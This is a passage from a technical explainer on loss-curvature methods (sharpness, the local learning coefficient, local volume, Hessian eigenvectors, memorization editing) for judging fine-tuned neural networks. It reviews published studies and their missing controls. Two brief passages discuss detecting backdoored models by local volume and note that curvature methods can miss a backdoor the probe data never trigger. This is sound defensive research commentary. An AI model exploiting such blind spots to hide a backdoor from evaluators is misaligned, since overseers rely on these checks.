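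The usual correction adds a small constant c to every eigenvalue before multiplying them. This is exactly right if training penalized large weights by adding ½c‖w‖² to the loss, because that penalty adds c to every eigenvalue. Otherwise, choosing c means deciding not to count volume far from the weights that training could plausibly reach.

The choice of c can determine which model has the larger estimated volume. With a threshold of 0.005, a direction with an eigenvalue of zero extends a distance of 1 if c is 0.01 and 10 if c is 0.0001. If one model has 1,000 more such directions than another, switching between these values changes the ratio of their volumes by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Evaluators should therefore use the same constant for all models and check whether the ranking stays the same when the constant changes. The correction also gives the same width whether the loss along a direction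 grows as x⁴ or stays constant.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, avoids this problem by measuring how quickly the volume shrinks as the threshold falls. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to individual points in weight space. Near a minimum, let V(T) be the volume of weights whose loss is within T of the minimum's. As T approaches zero, V(T) shrinks in proportion to a power of T, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

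For the loss x², the low-loss region has a width of 2√T, so the LLC is ½. For x⁴, the width is 2T^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. For a constant loss, the width doesn't depend on T, so the LLC is 0. If the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their LLCs add, so a minimum with n curved directions and no others has an LLC of n/2. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve whose width shrinks as √T, so the LLC there is ½. Adding the coefficients implied by how the loss rises along straight lines would wrongly give ¾.

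The LLC doesn't depend on how steep a direction is. Both ½x² and 50x² have an LLC of ½, although the second is 100 times as sharp. The LLC measures how many directions the data constrain and to what order, while sharpness measures how tightly the data constrain the steepest one. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, so the rescalings that make raw sharpness unreliable don't affect the LLC's true value.

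### Estimating the coefficient with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can measure V(T) directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the probed point w*:

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature, usually 1/log n. The samples follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), which favours low loss and weights close to w*. γ sets how strongly it favours closeness. If γ has little effect, each quadratic direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, however steep it is, and each quartic direction adds 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the expected ½ and ¼.

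The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step of size s updates the weights as follows:

w ← w − ½s[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s ξ

The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise for every weight. The evaluator runs the sampler, discards the steps before the loss stops rising, and averages the loss over the rest.

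Several settings can change the estimate. The guidance on the first three below comes from Lau and colleagues. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in the last one.

| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The samples don't spread out fully, and the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or meaningless |
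| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Wasted compute |
| Closeness γ | The samples can wander to places with lower loss, making the estimate negative | The pull towards w* swamps the effect of the loss |
| nβ | The samples can cross into another basin | The samples barely move, and the estimate is noisy |

The average acceptance probability is a standard diagnostic for numerical error in samplers, and Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size that keeps it between 0.9 and 0.95. In their guide, they say to increase the step size if the probability falls below this range, but that must be a slip, because a low value means the step is already too large.

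The estimate also depends on the sampler. In *From Global to Local* (2025), SGLD variants that adapt the step size for each weight, as Adam does, gave better estimates on deep linear networks than variants that don't. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses an adaptive variant for transformers.

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate depends on nβ and γ. For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues show that a direction with curvature μ contributes ½nβμ/(nβμ + γ). With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a curvature of 100 contributes almost exactly 0.5, a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.25, and a curvature of 0.000001 contributes 0.0005. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature is above γ/nβ. If nβ rises to 10,000, the direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.45 instead of 0.25, although the model hasn't changed.

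The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose true coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights. For ordinary networks, the true coefficient is unknown, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in only one respect. Their image classifiers had lower LLC estimates after training with higher learning rates or smaller batches, so LLC comparisons require matched control models as much as sharpness comparisons do.

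Large language models pose a more basic problem. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made γ large enough to prevent this, the samples reflected γ and almost nothing about the loss. They then computed the quadratic part of the estimate from the spectrum instead. It kept growing as they raised nβ because the spectrum had no gap between constrained and unconstrained directions. At one intermediate setting, the quartic correction was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The LLC estimate therefore seems to add very little to the spectrum within the region where this model's behaviour is preserved.

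### What the coefficient has tracked

The LLC has had its clearest successes in small transformers during training. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and used plateaus in its estimated LLC to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
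|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which word fragments tend to follow which |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases and the use of position |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Attention heads that continue repeated patterns |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The loss fell in every stage, so its direction alone would not have distinguished the third stage from its neighbours. In a second transformer, trained on linear regression problems, Hessian statistics didn't show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did. In that model's fourth stage, the LLC fell by 44 while many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero. The shrinkage plausibly caused the fall, because the outputs then stop depending on many other weights. But a transformer changes in many ways during training,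 so a search for something that coincides with each stage is likely to find something. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the LLC detects new structures in general.

An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested this on a toy network whose structure is well understood. The network passes a set of features through two hidden dimensions, and in the textbook case the effective rank of its weights jumps from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with different seeds showed a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments. But with less sparse data, where no such jump occurs, the LLC drifted about three times as much over training. The features also appeared around step 700, while the LLC effect coincided with the later jump in rank.

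The link within a single run could still hold despite the larger drift, because the two settings use different data and the LLC depends on the data. But the drift does make the size of a change in LLC poor evidence that a circuit, a group of components that jointly performs a task, has formed. Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B when they compared changes in a spectrum-based version of the LLC estimate with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on each component. The correlation was 0.47 for components outside the bracket-matching circuit but only 0.09 for those in it. They attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which a count of directions doesn't measure.

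There is little evidence about fine-tuned models. The experiments above use networks trained from scratch, and the closest case that Ji and colleagues cite is a 2026 application to a reward model (a model trained to score answers) with 9 billion weights. The method also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss. If fine-tuning stopped short of one, the sampler may find lower loss nearby, which can make the estimate negative. An evaluator can avoid negative estimates by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model's own predictions, which is zero at the probed point and can't go lower. The result then describes how tightly the weights determine the model's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

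### Local volume

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses the same KL divergence but estimates a volume instead of an exponent. This volume is the probability that random initial weights would land in a region around the trained model where its behaviour is nearly unchanged. In most of the paper's tests, "nearly unchanged" means an average KL divergence below 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). The region includes only points that a straight line from the model can reach without crossing this limit. Weighting the volume by the initialization distribution keeps it finite even if some weights have no effect.

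The basic estimator picks a random direction, finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit, and estimates the volume from rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. The average over all directions is correct, but a sample of realistic size almost always gives far too low an answer. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the rest. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 0.1, the geometric mean. But a random direction has components along all the short axes and typically reaches the edge at about 0.014, so the estimated volume is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰.

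Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using Adam's running estimates of squared gradients to sample flatter directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so a higher estimate is usually more accurate. In a network with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian to choose directions hardly helped, while using only its diagonal helped a lot. They suspect that the flattest directions at the probed point are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. If so, the curvature at that point gives a poor picture of the surrounding region.

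For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits normally used to store each one. Many trained weights may lie far outside the range that initialization makes likely, or the estimate may still be much too low. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth, so comparisons between models are more useful than absolute values.

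Scherlis and Belrose mainly compare two kinds of image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained the "poisoned" kind to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate set. It ended with a smaller local volume than the clean kind, even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary test images. This supports the idea that models that generalize badly occupy smaller regions, and the researchers hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the clean one only after about 30,000 steps, so an evaluator who compared the two at an earlier checkpoint would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

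In Pythia-31M, the estimated volume grew as the KL limit to the power n/2, as it would if the behaviour changed quadratically in every direction. LLC estimates usually imply a much smaller exponent. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that using KL divergence or weighting by the initialization distribution explains the difference. The sampling may also contribute, because a random direction almost always includes some steep components, so its radius r grows as the square root of the limit even if many other directions are quartic or completely flat. The n/2 exponent is therefore weak evidence that the model has no degenerate directions.

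## Reading curvature directions as model structure

Sharpness, trace and volume each reduce the loss surface around a model to a single number. Some researchers make a stronger claim about the directions of curvature. They argue that each eigenvector of the Hessian, or each group of eigenvectors with similar curvature, corresponds to a feature (a property of the input that the network has learned to detect) or a mechanism (a set of weights that together perform one kind of computation). If they are right, an evaluator could use the eigenvectors to list what a model learned from fine-tuning, and perhaps remove one learned feature or mechanism without affecting the others.

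### From eigenvectors to features

The argument, which researchers developed on an online forum, starts from the Gauss-Newton term. Suppose a network has one output, f(x), and the loss is half the squared error. If the network fits every example exactly, the Hessian H is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the examples, where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For any unit direction v, let

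φᵥ(x) = vᵀ∇f(x)

φᵥ(x) is how fast the output on example x changes as the weights move along v, and the curvature along v is the average of φᵥ(x)² over the examples. If u and v are two different eigenvectors, the average of φᵤ(x)φᵥ(x) is uᵀHv, which is zero. The eigenvectors therefore split the network's sensitivity into functions of the input that are orthogonal over the probe data. In the forum argument, these functions are the network's features.

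In a single linear layer, an evaluator can read the features from the eigenvectors. The output is a weighted sum of activations, so ∇f(x) is the list of activations, and an eigenvector proportional to (1, −2) represents the first activation minus twice the second. If two activations are always equal, the direction (1, −1) has zero curvature, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. The number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the number of independent features, and a network that uses fewer of them has a broader basin.

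The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix may not match a network's mechanisms, because a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and the mechanisms may overlap. Suppose a network with two weights uses one mechanism on half of the examples, where ∇f(x) is (1, 0), and another on the rest, where it is (1, 1). The top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.62), which lies between the two mechanisms. Rescaling the weights also changes the eigenvectors.

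### A test on handwritten digits

One participant in the forum discussions tried a related idea on a small handwritten-digit classifier. For each of the sharpest eigenvectors, they searched for the small change in the training data that would move the trained weights along it. Such a change might reveal the feature in a form that people could compare across networks. But a handful of misclassified or barely correct examples dominated every result.

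Cross-entropy probably explains much of this. For a yes-or-no question, the curvature factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the right answer has a probability of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999, so one borderline example can count as much as 250 confident ones. The sharpest eigenvectors of a well-trained classifier may therefore reflect its hardest examples better than its usual features. Another participant suggested weighting the examples differently to correct for this. The tester agreed that it might work but hadn't spent much time on it.

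The participant who suggested reweighting also doubted that such methods could reveal much about a network's internals, because they are local to the data, and networks with very different internals can behave identically there. This objection is slightly overstated for the Hessian, which depends on the weights as well as the outputs and so can differ between networks that behave identically. But a difference that comes only from rescaling, as in the earlier two-weight network, isn't a difference in mechanism. The objection is fully right about any mechanism that the probe data never activate. That mechanism's directions look flat however important it is on other inputs, so these methods can miss a backdoor that the probe data don't trigger.

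The tester later had more success with image generators. Two separately trained generators roughly agreed on how a given image could vary. But that test used derivatives with respect to the generators' inputs, and the tester acknowledged that it revealed little about their internals.

### Grades of evidence

An evaluator can easily find a direction that seems meaningful, because a large network has billions of directions and people are good at naming patterns. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, three grades of evidence that a direction has its claimed role.

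| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation with a label | Memorized text activates the direction more than other text does | The network may not rely on the direction when it recites |
| An edit with the predicted effect | Removing the direction stops recitation and spares other abilities | Any edit of that size might do the same |
| An edit that beats random and magnitude-matched directions | Removing other directions, with an equally large change to the weights, stops less recitation | The direction may combine several mechanisms |

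Removing random directions is a useful control only if it moves the weights about as far as removing the chosen ones. Suppose removing ten chosen directions moves the weights by a distance of 3 and stops 90 per cent of recitation, while removing ten random ones moves the weights by 0.1 and stops none. This comparison provides almost no evidence that the choice of directions matters, because the first edit is thirty times larger.

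### Why memorization can look flat on average

Earlier researchers associated memorization with sharp directions, reasoning that a small change to the weights easily breaks an exact memory. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the relationship reverses when one averages over many examples.

Suppose the probe data contain 1,000 examples. If a direction matters only to one memorized example and has a curvature of 500 there, its average curvature over the data is 0.5. A shared direction with a curvature of 5 on every example has an average of 5. The memorized direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the shared one on the memorized example, but ten times flatter on average.

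Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues say these directions largely cancel, but the curvature they measure is never negative and so can't cancel. The more common the memorized text is, the less averaging dilutes its direction. If the memorized example appeared 20 times among the 1,000, its direction would have an average curvature of 10 and would look more like a shared mechanism than the shared direction does. If it didn't appear at all, the average would be zero.

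The model's confidence may also make memorized directions look flat. Merullo and colleagues measure curvature with K-FAC, and tokens that the model predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to that measurement. A model that recites a passage perfectly probably predicts many of its tokens this confidently, so some memorized directions could look flat even on the memorized passage.

Some of the earlier evidence that memorized examples are sharp comes from curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. The two can differ greatly. If the output is wx, its sensitivity to the weight w is x, and its sensitivity to the input x is w. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless consider the distinction unimportant here. Input curvature is also a limited measure of memorization. In diffusion models, a type of image generator, the input curvatures on training and validation images separate as the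 model starts to memorize. But *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the curvature at an individual image can't be used to tell how often the model copied it.

### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the idea on the OLMo-2 language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They also trained image classifiers with 86 million weights, giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels that the classifiers could learn only by memorizing them. They don't describe fine-tuning any of these models, so applying their results to fine-tuned models is an extrapolation.

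The language-model experiments used about 20 million tokens to compute K-FAC's two small matrices for each weight matrix W in the feed-forward blocks. Pairing an eigenvector u of the gradient matrix with an eigenvector v of the input matrix gives a component uvᵀ, which has the same shape as W. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. W is the sum of all these components, each weighted by uᵀWv.

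The researchers first compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated different parts of the curvature spectrum. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-weight model, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorized text did. These differences are moderate, and they show only that activation correlates with whether text was labelled as memorized.

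They then edited the weights by keeping just enough of the sharpest components to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, which was 60 per cent for the larger language model, and setting the coefficients of the rest to zero. For example, if one of the two small matrices has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and the other has eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The sharpest accounts for 60 per cent of the total, so the edit would remove the other three.

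In the 7-billion-weight model, they applied the edit to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared it with BalancedSubnet and singular-value pruning. Given a list of passages to forget, BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off. Singular-value pruning removes the components that contribute least to a weight matrix, without using curvature or data. The table gives the percentage of passages each model still reproduced exactly, and its perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as predictions get worse.

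| Model and edit | Web passages | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, singular-value pruning | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, singular-value pruning | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
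| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

The quotes are the harder test because Merullo and colleagues used none of them to design or tune the edits. BalancedSubnet left most of the quotes intact, while the curvature edit suppressed most of them. The curvature edit didn't need a list of passages to forget, but it did need some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

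After the edit, the image classifier reproduced 3.5 per cent of the random labels, down from 81.6 per cent. It gave the correct label for 66.5 per cent of the randomly labelled images, up from 10.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2 per cent. Singular-value pruning suppressed the random labels just as well, but it recovered the correct label for only 58.9 per cent of the images and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8 per cent.

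### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues also ran the edited 7-billion-weight model on standard benchmarks and compared each score with that of the unedited model.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual recall without a source | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
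| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The edited model's poorer performance in maths seems to come largely from errors in calculation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in words, accuracy fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one example, the edited model wrote the same working as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder test of multistep arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent. Accuracy on logical expressions such as "False or not True" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent.

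The effect on factual recall fits the averaging argument. Recall of common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while recall of a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent relative to the original model. Few passages depend on any one rare fact, so the directions that store it would have low average curvature. However, the ranking of relations from rare to common came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is only approximate.

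Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorizes arithmetic or calculates it with precise, rarely used machinery. In either case, the directions it uses for arithmetic could be flat on average, because most text contains no arithmetic. Goodfire's plain-language summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the flat components as supporting memorized content and "other rarely-used patterns". The evidence better supports the link to rarely used patterns. Finding that a fine-tuned skill depends on flat components therefore doesn't show that the model merely memorized it.

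### The missing control

Merullo and colleagues show that their edit had the predicted effect. They don't report removing random components, or components whose removal changes the weights by the same amount, so they can't rule out that other edits of that size would have had similar effects.

This gap matters most for the web passages. A passage counts as recited only if the model gets all 48 tokens right. If an edited model got each token right 93 per cent of the time, it would recite only about 3 per cent of passages exactly. Almost any damage could therefore look like a targeted loss of memory. The quotes require only eight tokens, so a score of 16.1 per cent corresponds to getting each token right about 80 per cent of the time. That is harder to explain by general damage.

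The edited model got worse at arithmetic but better at Boolean expressions, although both needed several steps of written working. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but left accuracy on GSM8K at 61.0 per cent, so reducing recitation doesn't inevitably harm arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet was trained to preserve ordinary text while removing the chosen passages, so it can't replace a random edit as a control.

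On the 7-billion-weight model, singular-value pruning did about as well as the curvature edit on both sets of passages, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's small singular values may happen to line up with directions of low curvature, but they didn't test this directly. But the curvature edit did clearly better on quotes in the smaller language model and on correct labels in the image classifier. Curvature therefore seems to add some information about where memorized content lies, though perhaps not much in the largest model tested.

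The edit also doesn't fully erase the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the text in the prompt, the average length of the passage that the edited model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also warn that further training may bring suppressed memories back.

### Splitting changes in loss along directions

Other researchers use curvature directions to study when a model learns something. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) starts from the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden improvements on small groups of examples.

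The POLCA method collects one top Hessian eigenvector from each of a series of checkpoints, keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. For each token and each collected direction, it uses a quadratic approximation to estimate how much a stretch of training changed the loss on that token by moving the weights along that direction. It adds up these changes to get a curve for each token, then clusters tokens with similar curves.

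Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that they trained from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They checked whether any cluster consisted mostly of digits that required carrying a one. Such digits made up 51.4 per cent of the best cluster when they clustered tokens by their ordinary loss curves, and 97.3 per cent when they used POLCA.

They also replaced the eigenvectors with random perpendicular directions, a control missing from the memorization study. The best cluster was still 90.2 per cent carries. When they kept the Hessian but shuffled the order of the checkpoints used to build the directions, the figure was 85.6 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting the loss along many directions, and the eigenvectors' extra advantage on this measure is too small and unstable to mean much.

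In the POLCA analysis, the eigenvectors found many more late changes than random directions did. With eigenvectors, 35.5 per cent of clusters had their sharpest change after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with 3.1 per cent for random directions and 30.4 per cent for the shuffled version. This is good evidence that Hessian directions separate events that random directions mix together. But the link between clusters and labels is still only a correlation, because nobody removed a direction to test whether the model stopped carrying digits.

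Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a model with 40 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as a comma after a parenthetical phrase. They refined these descriptions by hand, and they compared their directions with random ones only for arithmetic. They acknowledge that one eigenvector may mix several concepts, as in the overlapping example above.

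### The loss kernel

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compare pairs of examples rather than identify individual directions. They sample many weight settings near the trained model with the noisy gradient method used to estimate the local learning coefficient, and record the loss on every example at each setting. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on each pair of examples. This covariance is high when the same weight changes raise the loss on both examples.

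The kernel is closely related to curvature. If the sampled changes were small, with independent Gaussian noise of variance s² in each weight, the covariance between examples i and j would be approximately

s²gᵢᵀgⱼ + ½s⁴tr(HᵢHⱼ)

where g and H are each example's own gradient and Hessian. Two examples whose losses slope and curve only along perpendicular directions have a covariance of zero. An example that the model memorized in a direction of its own would therefore have little covariance with any other. Unlike an eigenvector of the averaged Hessian, the kernel keeps this information about individual examples.

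Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that they trained to add and divide numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97). The kernel separated the two tasks into clusters, with covariances between tasks close to zero. A related one-dimensional score, based on the average rise in each example's loss, distinguished the tasks with an AUC of 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

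That test was easy, however, because the two tasks used separate input vocabularies. Changing the weights that represent a token used only for addition can't affect division, so some separation would appear even if the rest of the network handled both tasks the same way. Adam and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the model uses separate mechanisms.

The kernel also sorted 10,000 images, using Inception-v1, an image classifier, into groups that matched WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed smaller groups. The broad divisions appeared early in training and the finer ones later. This is again a correlation with labels. Pictures of dogs also resemble one another, so the grouping doesn't show that the network has a distinct mechanism for dogs.

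### Do a few sharp directions control fine-tuning?

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that a small number of high-curvature directions account for most of the improvement in a model's reward, the score that fine-tuning is meant to raise, and that this number doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. If so, an evaluator could concentrate on those directions and ignore almost all of the weight space.

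As part of their evidence, Liang and colleagues made random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tried 240 changes for each model and task, then estimated the expected best improvement from trying only N of them. After about 30 to 40 tries, further tries added little, whatever the size of the model. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models don't need larger searches, as they would if only one rare direction raised the reward.

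This result is weak evidence of how many directions are sharp. If the reward changes smoothly, about half of sufficiently small random steps raise it, in any number of dimensions. The best of several random draws also levels off as the number of draws grows, for ordinary statistical reasons. For a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.04 for 30 and 2.25 for 50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this flattening is a general effect.

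Liang and colleagues also observed that the reward often rose during fine-tuning and then fell. They reproduced this in a quadratic model with 128 directions, of which 16 had a curvature of 1 and the rest 0.05. The model improves quickly along the sharp directions, while random noise builds up slowly along the flat ones and eventually lowers the reward. This mechanism is plausible, but it requires only a wide gap between fast and slow directions, not a small number of sharp ones. They note that movement between basins could also contribute.

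They didn't measure the full Hessian spectra of these models, so their evidence doesn't show even a correlation between particular directions and the reward. Direct measurements of other fine-tuned models are mixed. RoBERTa's spectrum had a few large outliers, but Llama 2-7B's followed a power law, with no natural boundary between a few sharp directions and many flat ones.

An evaluator could test the claim by projecting a fine-tuning update separately onto the top 100 eigenvectors of the base model, onto 100 random directions, and onto everything outside the top 100. The evaluator would then rescale the three projections to the same length and add each one to a separate copy of the base weights. If the projection onto the top eigenvectors recovered most of the improvement in reward and the other two didn't, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

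## Judging how a fine-tuned model generalizes

Even if no single curvature direction corresponds to a mechanism, the overall sharpness around a fine-tuned model might still predict how well it does on new examples. This is the flat-minimum hypothesis, and it is based on the idea that the loss surface for new examples looks like a slightly shifted version of the surface for the training examples.

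Suppose the training loss is ½λw² and the test loss is ½λ(w − 0.1)². Training ends at w = 0, where the test loss is 0.5 if the curvature λ is 100, but only 0.005 if λ is 1. The same shift therefore raises the flatter model's test loss less. But two models can have different shifts, and the curvature of the training loss doesn't measure them. If the sharp model's loss surface shifts by 0.01 and the flat model's by 0.2, their test losses are 0.005 and 0.02, so the sharp model does better.

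Sharpness also appears in upper bounds on test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that this is weak support for using it to judge generalization, because a quantity can appear in such a bound without tracking the error. The VC dimension, a classic measure of how flexible a class of models is, for example, often correlates with generalization in the opposite direction from what its bound suggests.

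### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

The strong version of the hypothesis is that sharper models have higher test error. The weak version is that the flattest models generalize well, though some sharp ones may too. If only the weak version were true, an evaluator could take low sharpness as a sign that a model generalizes well, but couldn't conclude from high sharpness that it generalizes poorly.

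Researchers usually test the strong version with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of models, they check whether the sharper one also has the higher test error. τ is the number of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

| Model | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12% |
| B | 20 | 15% |
| C | 30 | 14% |
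| D | 40 | 18% |

The sharper model has the higher error in five of the six pairs, all except B and C, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would be 1 if the sharper model had the higher error in every pair, and −1 if it had the lower error in every pair.

Sharpness and error can correlate by chance. For 50 models in which the two are unrelated, Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a value of 0.15 would be weak evidence of a relationship.

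### CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the base CLIP model and the 71 fine-tuned versions mentioned earlier. Other researchers had fine-tuned those versions on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, choosing the learning rate, training length, weight decay and other settings at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly measured worst-case adaptive sharpness on batches of 256 training examples, allowing each weight to change by at most 0.2 per cent.

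The table gives τ between sharpness and test error, so positive values support the flat-minimum hypothesis. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set modelled on the original. The other four sets contain images that differ more from the training photographs, such as drawings or objects in unusual positions.

| Test set | With logit normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
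| ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet | −0.47 | −0.51 |

Sharpness was only weakly related to error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the shifted images, flatter models tended to do worse. A τ of −0.58 means the flatter model had the higher error in 79 per cent of pairs.

The learning rate probably explains much of the link between high sharpness and better results on unusual images. A low rate tends to leave a model sharper, but it also preserves more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, which helps with such images. High sharpness may therefore be a sign that fine-tuning changed the model less, rather than a benefit in itself.

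The result also depends on how one measures sharpness. With random rather than worst-case perturbations, τ on ImageNet-A was −0.67 at the smallest radius without logit normalization, but 0.23 at the largest radius with it. An evaluator who chose the definition after seeing the results could argue for either conclusion, so evaluators need to fix the definition in advance.

Flatter models also did not generalize better in a set of image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a smaller dataset. With logit normalization, worst-case sharpness had a rank correlation (τ) of −0.48 with ImageNet error, so sharper models tended to have lower error. The fine-tuned models generalized better than similar models trained only on ImageNet, even though their worst-case sharpness was significantly higher.

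### BERT models that differ only in their seed

The BERT experiment rules out the learning rate as an explanation, because the 50 fine-tuned copies differ only in their random seed. Their task was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Their results differ mainly on harder examples from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts.

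One such shortcut, lexical overlap, is to answer "yes" whenever both sentences use the same words. It fails on "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". Another is to answer "yes" if the second sentence is a contiguous run of words from the first, which HANS calls a subsequence. The third, constituent overlap, is to answer "yes" if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. A model using it would conclude from "Unless the train is late, we will leave" that the train is late.

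At the smallest radius, the rank correlation (τ) between worst-case sharpness and error was 0.04 on MNLI and ranged from −0.07 to −0.24 on the three HANS categories. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness can't distinguish the solutions that fine-tuning found.

That is fair for worst-case sharpness, but average-case sharpness did correlate with error on lexical overlap. At one radius, without logit normalization, τ was −0.58. That is almost six standard deviations from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 48 correlations computed for these models. But the sharper copies did better, contrary to the hypothesis. The correlation is also fragile, shrinking to −0.16 when the radius doubled.

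### Why the correlation fails

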